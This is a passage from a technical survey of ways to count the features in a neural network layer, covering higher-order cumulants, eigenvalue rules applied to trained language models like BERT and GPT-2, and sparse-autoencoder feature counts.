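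They then ran 500 trials at each setting, still with nine sources of equal power. When they processed each band separately and averaged the scores, the MDL-gap rule needed at least six samples per band to find all nine sources, and ten to succeed in over 90% of trials. It needed far fewer when they averaged the power across bands first. With that method and five samples per band, the rule began to find all nine when the source power was about an eighth of the noise power. SORTE, an older rule that looks for the point after which the gaps between eigenvalues become nearly uniform, did better still. With averaged bands, it gave the right count in over 80% of trials from a single sample per band. The virtual array makes it possible to count all nine sources, and rules other than MDL-gap can also do so.

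This method does not carry over to a neural network, because neurons have no positions of this kind. Nothing ties the covariance of neurons 3 and 5 to that of neurons 10 and 12. In a layer of width 4,096, a feature direction has 4,095 free parameters instead of one.

### Fourth-order cumulants

Sensor positions are unnecessary if the sources are independent and non-Gaussian. For a feature f with mean zero, the fourth cumulant is

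κ = E[f⁴] − 3(E[f²])²

where E means the average over inputs. It is zero for a Gaussian variable, and the fourth cumulant of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their fourth cumulants. A centred activation vector x has one such number for every choice of four coordinates a, b, c and d:

E[xₐx_b x_c x_d] − E[xₐx_b]E[x_c x_d] − E[xₐx_c]E[x_b x_d] − E[xₐx_d]E[x_b x_c]

These numbers fit into a matrix with a row for each pair (a, b) and a column for each pair (c, d). For independent features, it equals

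κ₁(w₁⊗w₁)(w₁⊗w₁)ᵀ + … + κ_q(w_q⊗w_q)(w_q⊗w_q)ᵀ

where w⊗w is the list of all products of two entries of w. The formula has the same form as the signal part of a covariance matrix, with w⊗w in place of w and κ in place of the variance. Chevalier, Albera and colleagues (2005), in *On the Virtual Array Concept for Higher Order Array Processing*, treat the entries of w⊗w as the sensors of another virtual array.

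For real data, the product of entries a and b is the same in either order, so only p(p + 1)/2 of the p² products are distinct. Two sensors can therefore act like as many as three, and six like as many as 21. The rank of the matrix equals the number of sources if the lists w⊗w are linearly independent and no source has a fourth cumulant of zero.

Gaussian noise adds nothing to this matrix, even if it is stronger at some sensors or correlated between them. As long as the noise is Gaussian, this removes the problem that made MDL overcount in large arrays. Sources in similar directions also become easier to separate. If the cosine of the angle between two directions is ρ, the cosine between their lists of products is ρ², so a cosine of 0.8 falls to 0.64.

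### Methods for radio signals

Ferréol, Albera and Chevalier (2005), in *Fourth-Order Blind Identification of Underdetermined Mixtures of Sources (FOBIUM)*, turned this into a method for finding the directions of radio sources. Radio data are complex-valued, and FOBIUM multiplies each entry of w by the complex conjugate of another. For identical sensors, each product depends only on the difference between two sensors' positions. There are at most p² − p + 1 such differences, counting zero, so that is the maximum number of sources. Sensors that respond differently to direction and polarization raise the limit to p².

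FOBIUM requires independent, non-Gaussian sources whose fourth cumulants all have the same sign. The sources must also differ in how their fourth-order cumulants change with time delay, which excludes two transmitters with the same modulation, symbol rate and carrier frequency. Ferréol and colleagues count the sources by applying a "classical source number detection test" to the eigenvalues of the fourth-order matrix. The usual justification for MDL would again not apply, because the matrix is not a sample covariance matrix and its smallest true eigenvalues are zero instead of σ².

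BIRTH, a method that uses sixth-order cumulants, does not need the condition on time delays. *Blind Identification of Underdetermined Mixtures Based on the Hexacovariance*, by Albera, Comon and colleagues, gives the same limits of p² − p + 1 and p² sources for this method. BIRTH requires the sixth-order cumulants to be nonzero and have the same sign. In one simulation, a ring of three identical sensors received signals from seven sources, exactly the limit. The test measured errors in the recovered directions for up to 10,000 samples, but not how often the method would find the right number of sources.

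The smallest case has three sources and two sensors. *Blind Channel Identification and Extraction of more Sources than Sensors* (Comon, 1998) gives one algorithm that finds the three directions and another that recovers the three signals. The second also requires the discrete set of values that each source can take. With more sources than sensors, no linear map can recover the signals, even when all the directions are known. For a network layer, sparsity could supply the missing information, as it does for the toy model's ReLU readout.

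### The pentagon at fourth order

Sparse features easily meet the non-Gaussian condition. In the toy model, a feature that is active on 5% of inputs has a fourth cumulant of about 0.008, 31 times the square of its variance.

In a two-dimensional layer, the pentagon's covariance matrix gives a count of 0. At fourth order, a feature in the direction (cos θ, sin θ) has the coordinate products cos²θ, cos θ sin θ (twice) and sin²θ. Summing over the five features gives a matrix with eigenvalues 2.5κ, 1.25κ, 1.25κ and 0. The zero eigenvalue comes from the duplicated product, so it appears for any set of features.

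The rank is therefore 3. Two independent features could not produce a rank above 2, so there must be at least three, but the matrix does not establish that there are five. Seven features in a regular heptagon, each with five-sevenths the variance and fourth cumulant of one of the five, would give the same mean, covariance matrix, and third- and fourth-order cumulants.

The other shapes from the toy model give mixed results:

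| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Maximum rank at fourth order | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

The tetrahedron has more features than dimensions, and its fourth-order rank gives the right number of features and is below the maximum. The square antiprism's rank is also below the maximum, but it gives the wrong number. The antiprism's eight directions all satisfy x² + y² = 2z², a linear relation between products, so only five of the eight lists are linearly independent. A rank below the maximum therefore does not prove that the count is complete.

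Features in opposite directions are a separate problem, because w and −w have identical products. Other cumulants do not help, because the layer outputs the difference between the two features, which has the same distribution as a single feature that can be positive or negative. In the layer that holds rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails, the fourth-order rank is 4 if the features are independent, because heads and tails count as one.

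### Higher orders and their cost in samples

Higher-order cumulants can separate the pentagon's features. In a plane, the matrix of order 2r has r + 1 distinct products, so its rank is at most r + 1. If the relevant cumulants are nonzero, the pentagon has ranks 4, 5 and 5 at orders six, eight and ten, where the maximum ranks are 4, 5 and 6. Order ten is the first at which the rank equals the number of features, five, and is also below the maximum.

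In principle, there is no limit on the number of features that can be identified. According to a theorem cited by Wang and Seigal (2024) in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, the full distribution of x determines the directions of independent, non-Gaussian sources, up to order and scale, exactly when no two directions lie on the same line. But the theorem assumes unlimited data, and the evenly spaced arrangements that appear in toy models are especially hard to recover from finite samples.

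*Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (Xiao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) considers ten independent sources along evenly spaced lines in two dimensions. The number of sources, their distribution and the spacing are known, and only the rotation of the whole pattern has to be estimated. Getting within 4.5° with a probability of at least 75% still takes at least about 60 million samples. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of sources. For the distribution in this example, once there are many sources, each extra one multiplies it by between about 4.6 and 10.7 on average.

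The difficulty comes from symmetry. For q evenly spaced lines and symmetric sources, every cumulant of order below 2q stays the same when the pattern rotates. The five lines of the pentagon are evenly spaced, so with symmetric features their orientation would first show at order ten or later. The toy model's features are never negative, so odd orders are useful too, and the fivefold pattern already appears at order five. Estimating a rotation is a different task from counting, although both depend on high-order cumulants here. Uneven spacing can make the rotation much easier to estimate, because even the covariance matrix may then contain information about it.

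### Features that occur together

A network's features are less likely to be independent than non-Gaussian. For example, a feature for French text and one for accented letters will often be active on the same inputs. The fourth-order matrix then contains extra terms that don't belong to any single feature, and its rank no longer equals the number of features.

The features must be independent, not just uncorrelated. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and are always active together, on 24% of inputs, with independent Gaussian strengths when active. They are uncorrelated but dependent, since each is active exactly when the other is. Their fourth-order matrix has three nonzero eigenvalues in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1, the same as for the toy model's pentagon. With the right variance for the strengths, the two features also match the pentagon in mean, covariance, and third- and fourth-order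 cumulants. A rank of 3 can therefore come from five independent features or from two dependent ones, so without independence it does not even show that there are at least three features.

*Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) shows that sources don't always have to be fully independent for their directions to be determined. For orthogonal mixtures, which have no more sources than dimensions, cumulants almost always determine the directions if the sources are pairwise mean independent, meaning that knowing one source's value does not change the expected value of another. The two features above meet this condition but are an exception, because their joint distribution stays the same after any rotation. Dropping the condition for even one pair of sources generally makes the directions impossible to determine. French text and accented letters would violate the condition, since each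 makes the other more likely.

### A layer of width 4,096

For p = 4,096, the fourth-order matrix has p(p + 1)/2 = 8,390,656 rows after removing duplicates, so we could use its rank to count up to about 8.4 million features. Storing the whole matrix at four bytes per number would take about 280 terabytes. Many entries are equal because the order of the four coordinates doesn't matter, but storing each distinct value once would still take 47 terabytes.

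Sampling error is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. If many features are active at once, the activations are nearly Gaussian, and their products vary by chance in all M = 8.4 million directions. Applying the detection threshold for large arrays to these products gives a rough condition for a feature to stand out:

κ > 2(qv/p)² √(M/N)

where v is the variance of each feature. With ten equally strong features per dimension in random directions, each active on 1% of inputs, this requires about 11 million inputs. If each is active on 10% of inputs, it requires about 1.9 billion, because a more frequent feature is closer to Gaussian and more features interfere at once. Researchers already use that much data for dictionary learning, another method that relies on sparsity. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, put the training data for one public collection of dictionaries at 4 to 16 billion tokens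 each.

A tensor decomposition can in principle count more features than the rank of the matrix. It splits the table of cumulants into individual terms, each the fourth power of one direction. The theorems that Wang and Seigal use show that this decomposition is unique, with few exceptions, if the directions are in general position and there are fewer than about (p + 1)(p + 2)(p + 3)/24 features, or about 2.9 billion at width 4,096. But the decomposition is hard to compute in general, and the directions in the toy model's tidy shapes are not in general position.

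Recent work on neural networks uses cumulants and non-Gaussianity for other purposes. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) follows cumulants of up to fourth order through a network to predict its average output, calculating them from the weights instead of estimating them from samples. The networks have random weights and a width of 256. A full fourth-order table at this width has 4.3 billion entries. A factorized form needs on the order of 256³, or about 17 million, and an equally compact form at width 4,096 would need about 69 billion. Wu and colleagues derived the factorized form for random networks with Gaussian inputs, so it may not work for trained language models.

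Liu and Han applied independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for non-Gaussian directions, to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. They used a million activation vectors per layer and a smoother measure of non-Gaussianity than the fourth cumulant. In all three models, the directions ICA found were much more non-Gaussian than random ones, and many had a recognizable meaning, such as a grammatical pattern or a type of context. These results support the idea that meaningful directions in real networks are non-Gaussian, but they don't show that the directions are independent.

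The standard fitting procedure also gave an acceptable result for only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. That rose to 10 after Liu and Han scaled every activation vector to the same length and accepted layers in which 95% of the components had converged. This scaling complicates counting features, because dividing by the length makes every coordinate depend on all the active features, so the activations are no longer a simple sum. Their version of ICA also finds at most p directions. Liu and Han choose the number of components before fitting and halve it if the fit fails, so that number is not an estimate of q.

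## Trained networks: eigenvalue counts of real activations

Researchers were counting the dimensions of hidden layers long before anyone wrote about superposition in neural networks. In 1991, while studying early stopping (ending training before a network overfits), Weigend and Rumelhart used the term "effective dimension of hidden units" for the rank of the covariance matrix of the units' activities. Weigend published *On Overfitting and the Effective Number of Hidden Units* in 1993.

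Also in 1993, Levin, Leen and Moody used the eigenvectors to make networks smaller (*Fast Pruning Using Principal Components*). They warned that directions with little variance can still matter for the output, so they scored each direction by its eigenvalue times the squared length of its outgoing weights. For example, a direction with variance 0.01 and a weight of 20 contributes 4 to the variance of the output, while a direction with variance 1 and a weight of 1 contributes 1, even though an eigenvalue rule would rank the second direction far higher.

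For linear regression with m outputs, they derived a cut-off from an earlier criterion of Akaike's, which removes a direction if its score is below 2m/N times the mean squared training error. They tried this on a polynomial with 11 terms fitted to 20 noisy points. The formula suggested removing three directions, and removing the four lowest-scoring ones reduced the average test error from 0.0183 to 0.0126. In multilayer networks, they removed a direction only if the error on held-out data did not rise. The number of directions left is then the number needed for the task, which can be far smaller than the number of properties the layer represents.

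### Networks with a known answer

Checking a count requires knowing in advance how many dimensions a network should use, which is possible for small transformers trained on hidden Markov processes. Such a process moves at random among a few hidden states and emits tokens with probabilities that depend on the state. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each state given the tokens so far. With three states, the probabilities add up to 1, so two of them determine the third, and theory predicts activations that vary in two dimensions.

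Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained one-layer transformers of width 64 on processes with three states and three tokens. When they plotted the leading principal components of the final activations, the points formed nearly the same intricate pattern as the theoretical probabilities. The table gives the share of variance in these components for four versions of the process.

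| Chance of moving to each other state | Chance that a state emits its own token | First component | First two | First three | Components needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.2 | 96.2% | 98.3% | 99.4% | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | 49.5% | 76.8% | 98.1% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 65.0% | 85.9% | 96.9% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 46.0% | 71.0% | 88.6% | 6 |

The activations occupy very few of the 64 dimensions, as predicted, but the 95% count is never exactly 2. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that the dimensionality is higher in the last two rows because the process there always leaves its current state, which makes the ideal predictions oscillate. That doesn't explain the second row, where the third component alone holds 21% of the variance. In the first row, one component holds 96% of the variance, even though the process is symmetric in its three states and the ideal probabilities therefore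 vary equally in both dimensions. An eigenvalue count includes all variation in the activations, and that component probably reflects something the network represents that the theory doesn't cover, perhaps the token's position in the sequence.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested a prediction about how many dimensions a network uses to track several processes at once. They ran five processes side by side, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, and merged the five outputs into one token from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the training data marks the tokens as combinations. A network could track every combination of hidden states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10 and loses no information if the processes are independent.

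The main model had four layers and a width of 120. Before training, it took about 100 components to explain 95% of the variance. The number fell below ten early in training and then settled at 11. Tracking all the combinations would have taken 135 components, more than the model's width allows, but models of width 480 gave similar results. The network also represented the processes in separate, nearly perpendicular subspaces.

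This is about as close as an eigenvalue count has come to a known answer in a trained network, but it still gives the number of dimensions, not the number of processes. To find the five processes, Shai and colleagues had to vary each one while holding the others fixed, which they could do only because they had built the data.

The count also changes during training. In another experiment, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, so that tracking the processes separately no longer gave the best predictions. The activations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, but with heavy noise they later spread into more dimensions. In simple recurrent networks, ten components explained 95% of the variance at small widths, but in wider networks the curve of explained variance was smoother and had no clear corner at ten.

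These networks meet most of the conditions under which eigenvalue counts ought to work. Ten dimensions fit easily into a width of 120, so superposition is unnecessary, and all five processes are active on every input, so none is rare. A language model trained on ordinary text has far more to represent than it has dimensions, so success here is little evidence that eigenvalue counts would work on one.

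### The Marchenko–Pastur edge in BERT

Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *RMT-KD*, applied the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law to trained networks, including BERT-base, an early transformer language model with 12 layers and a width of 768. Their aim was compression. They treat eigenvalues above the edge as signal and everything below it as noise that the network can do without. The procedure has five steps:

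1. Train the network on a task until its accuracy passes a set level.
2. Run 10% of the training data through it and compute the eigenvalues of one layer's activations.
3. Set σ² to the median eigenvalue, then adjust it to bring the Marchenko–Pastur curve as close as possible to the histogram of eigenvalues.
4. Keep only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed the curve's upper edge, and narrow the layer to those directions.
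5. Retrain the smaller network to match both the correct labels and the outputs of the larger one. Then move on to another layer.

On three language tasks, this method removed 80.9% of BERT-base's parameters. The reported change in accuracy is a 2% loss in the abstract, a 1.8% gain in the results table, and at most 2 to 3 percentage points in the discussion. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* repeats the 1.8% gain. The safest reading is that accuracy changed by a few points at most. The method also removed 58.8% of the parameters of a six-layer BERT and 47.7% of those of ResNet-50, an image classifier.

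The number of parameters in a weight matrix between two layers is proportional to the product of their widths, so an 81% cut in parameters doesn't mean that 81% of the directions were noise. If every matrix shrank equally on both sides, keeping 44% of the directions would cut the parameters by 81%.

The method's weak point is its sensitivity to the starting value of the noise level, σ². Ettori (2026) describes the method at greater length in the thesis *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* and repeats the procedure with σ² starting at different percentiles of the spectrum instead of the median. Below the 20th percentile, the method removed less than 30% of the parameters. Between the 40th and 50th, it removed 60 to 80%, and accuracy fell by one or two points. Above the 60th, accuracy fell steeply.

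The results depend strongly on the starting point of the fit in step 3. If the spectrum contained a clear bulk of noise, the fit should find the same σ² from any reasonable starting point, so it is not locating a noise level. Ettori recommends the 40th to 50th percentile because it gives the best balance of size and accuracy, which is a sensible way to compress a network but does not measure the noise.

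The resulting count is also hard to trust for a simpler reason. With many more inputs than dimensions, the edge is only slightly above σ² (1.18σ² for p = 768 and N = 100,000). If the fit leaves σ² near the median eigenvalue, the rule will keep somewhat less than half of the directions in almost any layer, because about half of the eigenvalues are above the median.

### Is the part below the edge noise?

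Ettori and colleagues discarded all the directions below the edge, layer by layer, and the compressed BERT still classified sentence sentiment and detected duplicate questions about as accurately as before. This supports calling those directions noise, because accuracy should have dropped if they had held something essential to the tasks.

But the network retrains after every cut, so it can move information into the remaining directions. The result shows that a smaller network can learn the task, but it doesn't show that the discarded directions carried no information. Applying the same retraining after a random projection to the same width would help to tell whether those directions were empty or the network recovered by retraining. Ettori and colleagues instead compare their method with other compression techniques, which removed between 40 and 55% of the parameters of the two BERT models.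 They also call the directions above the edge "causal", but Levin and colleagues had already pointed out that a large variance is no evidence of a large effect on the output.

Average accuracy is also a poor test for rare features. If a feature matters for one input in 10,000, losing it lowers accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. Such a feature has little variance, so it is likely to lie below the edge, and with superposition the whole bulk can consist of features. The three tasks are also narrow. A network can lose most of its information about chemistry with no noticeable drop in its accuracy at telling positive sentences from negative ones.

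*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026), a study of weights, gives some idea of what a harder test would find. It applies the same kind of edge to the attention weight matrices (query, key, value and output) of 11 language models. The squared singular values of these matrices measure how strongly each matrix amplifies different directions, not the variances of activations. The paper describes the split at this edge as a "diagnostic signal/noise proxy" and warns that trained weights often have heavy-tailed spectra that the law does not fit.

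They then set singular values on one side of the edge to zero and tested the models without retraining them. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and MMLU consists of exam questions from many academic subjects. Random guessing gets about 25% on both.

| Model | What they removed | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | All 112,458 values above the edge | 81.4% → 25.6% | 62.7% → 26.9% |
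| LLaMA-1-7B | 139,423 random values below the edge | 76.1% → 75.4% | 35.2% → 29.2% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 186,273 random values below the edge | 76.0% → 71.0% | 45.8% → 32.9% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 7,013 random values below the edge, in value matrices only | 82.1% → 64.9% | 66.0% → 25.4% |

The values above the edge matter most in Mistral. But removing the values below it erased well over half of LLaMA-1's advantage over guessing on MMLU, and almost none of it on HellaSwag. Dewage and colleagues conclude that knowledge is spread more widely across the spectrum than the skills HellaSwag tests. Someone who had tested LLaMA-1 only on HellaSwag would have had good reason to call the values below the edge noise.

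The most striking result is for LLaMA-3, where removing 7,013 singular values, only about a quarter of those below the edge in the value matrices, reduced MMLU accuracy to chance. Several attention heads in this model share each set of values, so the value matrices are smaller than the query matrices. Dewage and colleagues think this spreads the value matrices' learned structure over many singular values instead of a few dominant ones.

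These results show that the Marchenko–Pastur edge can separate strong structure from weak structure, with little noise on either side, but they don't prove that activations behave the same way. A fairer test of the claim about BERT would be to remove the low-variance directions of activations without retraining, then test the model on rare knowledge.

### Spectra without a floor

Ettori and colleagues plot eigenvalue spectra from a BERT-base model trained to classify sentiment. The spectra don't show the flat floor that Wax and Kailath's model needs. In the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, most eigenvalues are near zero and a few exceed the edge. In deeper layers, the spectrum is broader and declines smoothly, and a larger share of the eigenvalues exceeds the edge.

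The embedding layer looks like the classical picture of a few signals above a noise floor, but a histogram can hide large differences between small eigenvalues. Eigenvalues of 0.001 and 0.01 both look like zero beside an eigenvalue of 5, yet one is ten times the other, and the description-length rule depends on ratios. If the bottom group varied that much, the rule would treat it as a mixture of noise and signal.

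When a spectrum declines gradually, the count can depend strongly on the threshold. In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-2, another early language model with a width of 768. They fitted a linear map from each layer's activations to the next layer's and counted the singular values above a chosen fraction of the largest. In layer 3 the count was 64 with a threshold of one tenth and 507 with a threshold of 10⁻⁸. In the first two layers it stayed near 763 at every threshold.

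These numbers describe the map between layers, so they are not counts of the dimensions of the activations. The smallest thresholds are close to the computation's rounding error, and Fu and colleagues advise against going below 10⁻⁷. Their default of 10⁻⁵ is a reasonable compromise, but layer 3's spectrum gives no particular reason to choose it. The count also depends on the fitting method. In a separate comparison, it averaged 43.9 with ordinary least squares and 86.8 with ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients.

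None of these studies uses the Wax–Kailath rule, but it is easy to work out how the rule would respond to a smooth spectrum. Suppose that the eigenvalues of a layer of width 768 are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/768. Ignoring sampling error, the different rules give approximately these counts:

| Rule | 10,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs | 1,000,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDL | 155 | 475 | 710 |
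| Marchenko–Pastur edge, with σ² at the median | 235 | 325 | 364 |
| 90% of variance | 373 | 373 | 373 |
| Effective rank | 152 | 152 | 152 |
| Participation ratio | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Largest ratio between neighbours | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The MDL count grows with N here for the same reason it does with unequal noise. The other measures vary less with N, but they range from 1 to 373, and there is no correct count to compare them with because a spectrum like this has no point where signal ends and noise begins.

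### Centring and scale

How the data is prepared can change the count by a large factor, even when the rule is fixed. The most basic step is to subtract the mean activation vector. Without it, the matrix contains an extra term, the mean vector times its own transpose, which usually adds one very large eigenvalue.

If a layer of width 4,096 has uncorrelated coordinates, each with mean 1 and variance 1, then after centring all the eigenvalues are 1 and the participation ratio is 4,096. Without centring, the largest eigenvalue is 4,097 and the participation ratio is 4.0. The effective rank falls less, to 128, and MDL would count one source although there are none. Fu and colleagues subtract the mean, but Ettori and colleagues' formula does not. They justify this by assuming that the activations of normalized layers have a mean near zero, an assumption worth checking before relying on the count.

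The scale of the individual coordinates is a harder problem, because it is partly arbitrary. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but makes the neuron's variance 100 times larger. In a layer of 4,096 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, rescaling a single neuron this way lowers the participation ratio from 4,096 to about 1,250. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different eigenvalue counts.

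One response is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, which amounts to using the correlation matrix instead of the covariance matrix. This removes the effect of the rescaled neuron. But it also enlarges coordinates that barely vary, and it generally makes the noise unequal across coordinates if it was equal before.

Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane (1994) faced this choice in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, where they ran principal component analysis on "contributions", the products of a unit's activation and its outgoing weights. They found the covariance matrix more informative than the correlation matrix because it takes the size of the weights into account. Contributions also solve the problem of the rescaled neuron, since the two factors of 10 cancel. But they describe how the next layer uses the activations, so the count omits any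 property that the next layer doesn't use.

Language models may well have a few coordinates with much more variance than the rest. Dewage and colleagues looked for unusually large rows and columns in the attention weights that read from or write to the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. In LLaMA-2-7B, the output weights for coordinate 1512 stood out in all 32 layers. This suggests that attention writes strongly to that coordinate, although large weights alone don't prove a large variance. It makes sense to check whether a few coordinates hold most of the variance before trusting any count, and to repeat the count without them.

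### Tokens and texts

The formulas for MDL and the Marchenko–Pastur edge require a number of samples. The number of tokens is too high a value to use, because tokens from the same passage share a topic, a language and a style, and so provide less information than the same number of independent samples.

Suppose someone records activations from a layer of width 768 on 2,000 passages of 512 tokens each, a little over a million tokens in all. If the tokens were independent, the upper edge for pure noise would be 1.06σ². If the noise instead stayed constant throughout each passage, there would be only 2,000 independent samples, and the edge would be 2.62σ². Using the first edge when the second is closer to the truth would count many noise eigenvalues as signals. Real text lies between these extremes, and different features persist for different numbers of tokens, so no single corrected N is right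 for all of them. Taking one token from each passage avoids most of the problem but discards nearly all the data.

Images raise the same difficulty. When applying the method to ResNet-50, Ettori counts every position in an image as a separate sample, although neighbouring positions usually look alike.

The choice of text matters because a feature that never varies in the sample adds nothing to the covariance matrix. For example, when Shai and colleagues varied one process at a time in the network trained on five processes, the 95% counts for the five data sets added up to 14, or just under three each. Pooling those data sets gave a count of 12 for the same network. Likewise, the eigenvalues of BERT on sentiment data describe how its activations vary across that data. Ettori and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the sample and may be less robust when the inputs change.

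Ettori also describes EigenTrack, which uses this sensitivity to estimate whether a language model is making things up. It computes eigenvalues over a sliding window of recent activations while the model is writing, then passes the entropy of the spectrum, the gaps between eigenvalues and the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law to a small classifier. With windows of 25 to 50 tokens, EigenTrack gave a fabricated answer a higher score than a sound one more than 88% of the time for most of the seven models tested. The classifier learns from examples which changes in the spectrum matter, so the method doesn't need a count of the signal eigenvalues.

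## Sparse autoencoders: counting features with a learned dictionary

A count of a layer's eigenvalues can't exceed the layer's width, so researchers who look for more features than dimensions usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. The dictionary can have far more entries than the layer has dimensions. But researchers choose the number of entries before training, so that number is not itself a count of features.

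### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE with m dictionary entries computes a code, which is a list of m numbers, and uses it to rebuild the activation vector:

z = ReLU(Vx + b) and x̂ = Uz + c

The columns of U are the dictionary's directions, and b and c are offsets. Training adjusts V, U, b and c to reduce the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the code, and λ sets its weight. The directions usually have a fixed length, because longer directions would allow smaller code values and so a smaller penalty. A newer type of sparse autoencoder, TopK, has no sparsity penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest code values.

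In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained several types of SAE on 500 million tokens of text. For Gemma 2 2B, a language model of width 2,304, each dictionary had 73,728 entries, or 32 per dimension.

Any p linearly independent directions can rebuild every activation vector, so further entries are useful only because the loss includes a sparsity penalty. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, suppose only the first feature is active, at a value of 1. A dictionary with all five directions needs one entry, for a total activation of 1. Without the first direction, its two neighbours can still rebuild the vector, but each needs a value of 1.62, for a total of 3.24. Learning the missing direction therefore reduces the loss even though it adds nothing to the span.

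The same penalty causes errors when features occur together. If both neighbours are active at a value of 1, their sum is 0.62 times the first direction, so the code with the smallest penalty uses only the first entry, whose feature is absent. Sometimes the loss doesn't determine a unique code. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that several sparse codes can represent the same activation vector equally well, even when the dictionary is fixed.

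### From a dictionary to a count

Bereska and colleagues use a trained SAE to compute an effective number of features. They add up each entry's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries, which gives shares s₁ to sₘ. The count is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ)

They measure superposition by the ratio F/p. F has the same formula as the effective rank, but with dictionary entries in place of eigenvalues, so it can be larger than p. Five equally active entries in a two-dimensional layer give F = 5 and a ratio of 2.5. Unequal activity lowers F, just as unequal eigenvalues lower the effective rank. Rare and weak features therefore count for less than common and strong ones, which is reasonable for a measure of capacity in use but makes F underestimate the number of features.

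The penalty also distorts the shares. When the loss is at its minimum, each active value is λ/2 below the value that would best fit the residual from the other entries (for directions of length 1). This fixed reduction removes a larger fraction of the activation from weak features than from strong ones. The formula in Bereska and colleagues' appendix divides by λ instead of subtracting λ/2, so it doesn't capture this effect.

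To validate the measure, they trained 100 of Elhage and colleagues' toy models, each with 20 features and five neurons, at many levels of sparsity. They then trained SAEs with 40 entries on 10,000 activation vectors from each model. The results correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the toy models' own weights. An alternative measure, the sum of squared weights divided by the width, gave ratios of 0.1 to 0.7 on the SAEs' weights, but the correct range was about 1 to 4.

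A correlation of 0.94 means that the SAE counts put the models in nearly the right order. It is weak evidence that the counts are right, because a measure that always returned half the true value would have a correlation of 1.

Bereska and colleagues also tested whether the count keeps growing as the dictionary grows. They trained a network with 64 hidden neurons on three tasks, each to determine whether the number of 1s among four particular bits is odd or even, and fitted SAEs with 32 to 1,024 entries to it. With λ between 0.1 and 1, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With λ = 0.01, it was still rising at the largest size, and with λ = 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether. They attribute the growth at λ = 0.01 to feature splitting, in which several entries share what a single entry covers in a smaller dictionary. The plateau is encouraging, but a strong enough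 penalty could also make the count level off at the wrong number.

They then applied the measure to Pythia-70M, a small language model of width 512, using existing SAEs with 32,768 entries each. The effective feature count peaked in an early MLP (the part of each transformer layer that processes tokens one at a time), fell in the middle layers and partly recovered later. It was highest in MLPs and lowest in attention. At the peak, about 21,000 entries were active on at least some of the text. The main text gives an effective count of 5,600 there, or 11 per dimension, but a plot caption gives 10,000, or 20 per dimension. Because these figures disagree, the pattern across layers is more informative than the counts.

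Bereska and colleagues raised their objection to eigenvalues, that the rank cannot exceed p, while trying to find dictionary entries that always activate together. They applied this limit to the covariance matrix of the code. The limit holds for the activations and any linear function of them, but the code is computed with a ReLU, which is not linear. If the pentagon's features are active one at a time with varying strength, the activations have rank 2, but the covariance matrix of the five-entry code ReLU(Wᵀx) has rank 5. Eigenvalues could therefore still help find redundant entries, although they would describe the SAE's code rather than the layer.

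### Is F a minimum number of neurons?

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. They base this on Shannon's source coding theorem, but that theorem is about bits. When five alternatives are equally likely, F is 5, and naming one of them takes at least log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits on average. This doesn't determine how many neurons are needed, because a single neuron can take many different values.

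F can exceed the number of neurons needed. Shi and colleagues describe three nonnegative features whose directions lie 120° apart in a plane. If only one is active at a time, a ReLU readout recovers its value exactly, so two neurons are enough. If the three are equally active overall, F is 3.

F can also be too low. Suppose five features can occur in any combination, with one accounting for 96% of the activation and the other four for 1% each. F is then 1.25, but a linear readout needs five dimensions to recover all five features without error.

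One experiment by Bereska and colleagues does fit their interpretation. They compressed small transformers that reverse or sort a short sequence. These models had about 12 effective features for reversing and 10 for sorting, and performance worsened once the width fell below that count. Bereska and colleagues suggest that features in such tasks are not sparse enough to share dimensions, in which case F may be close to the required width.

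### Describing five directions in two dimensions

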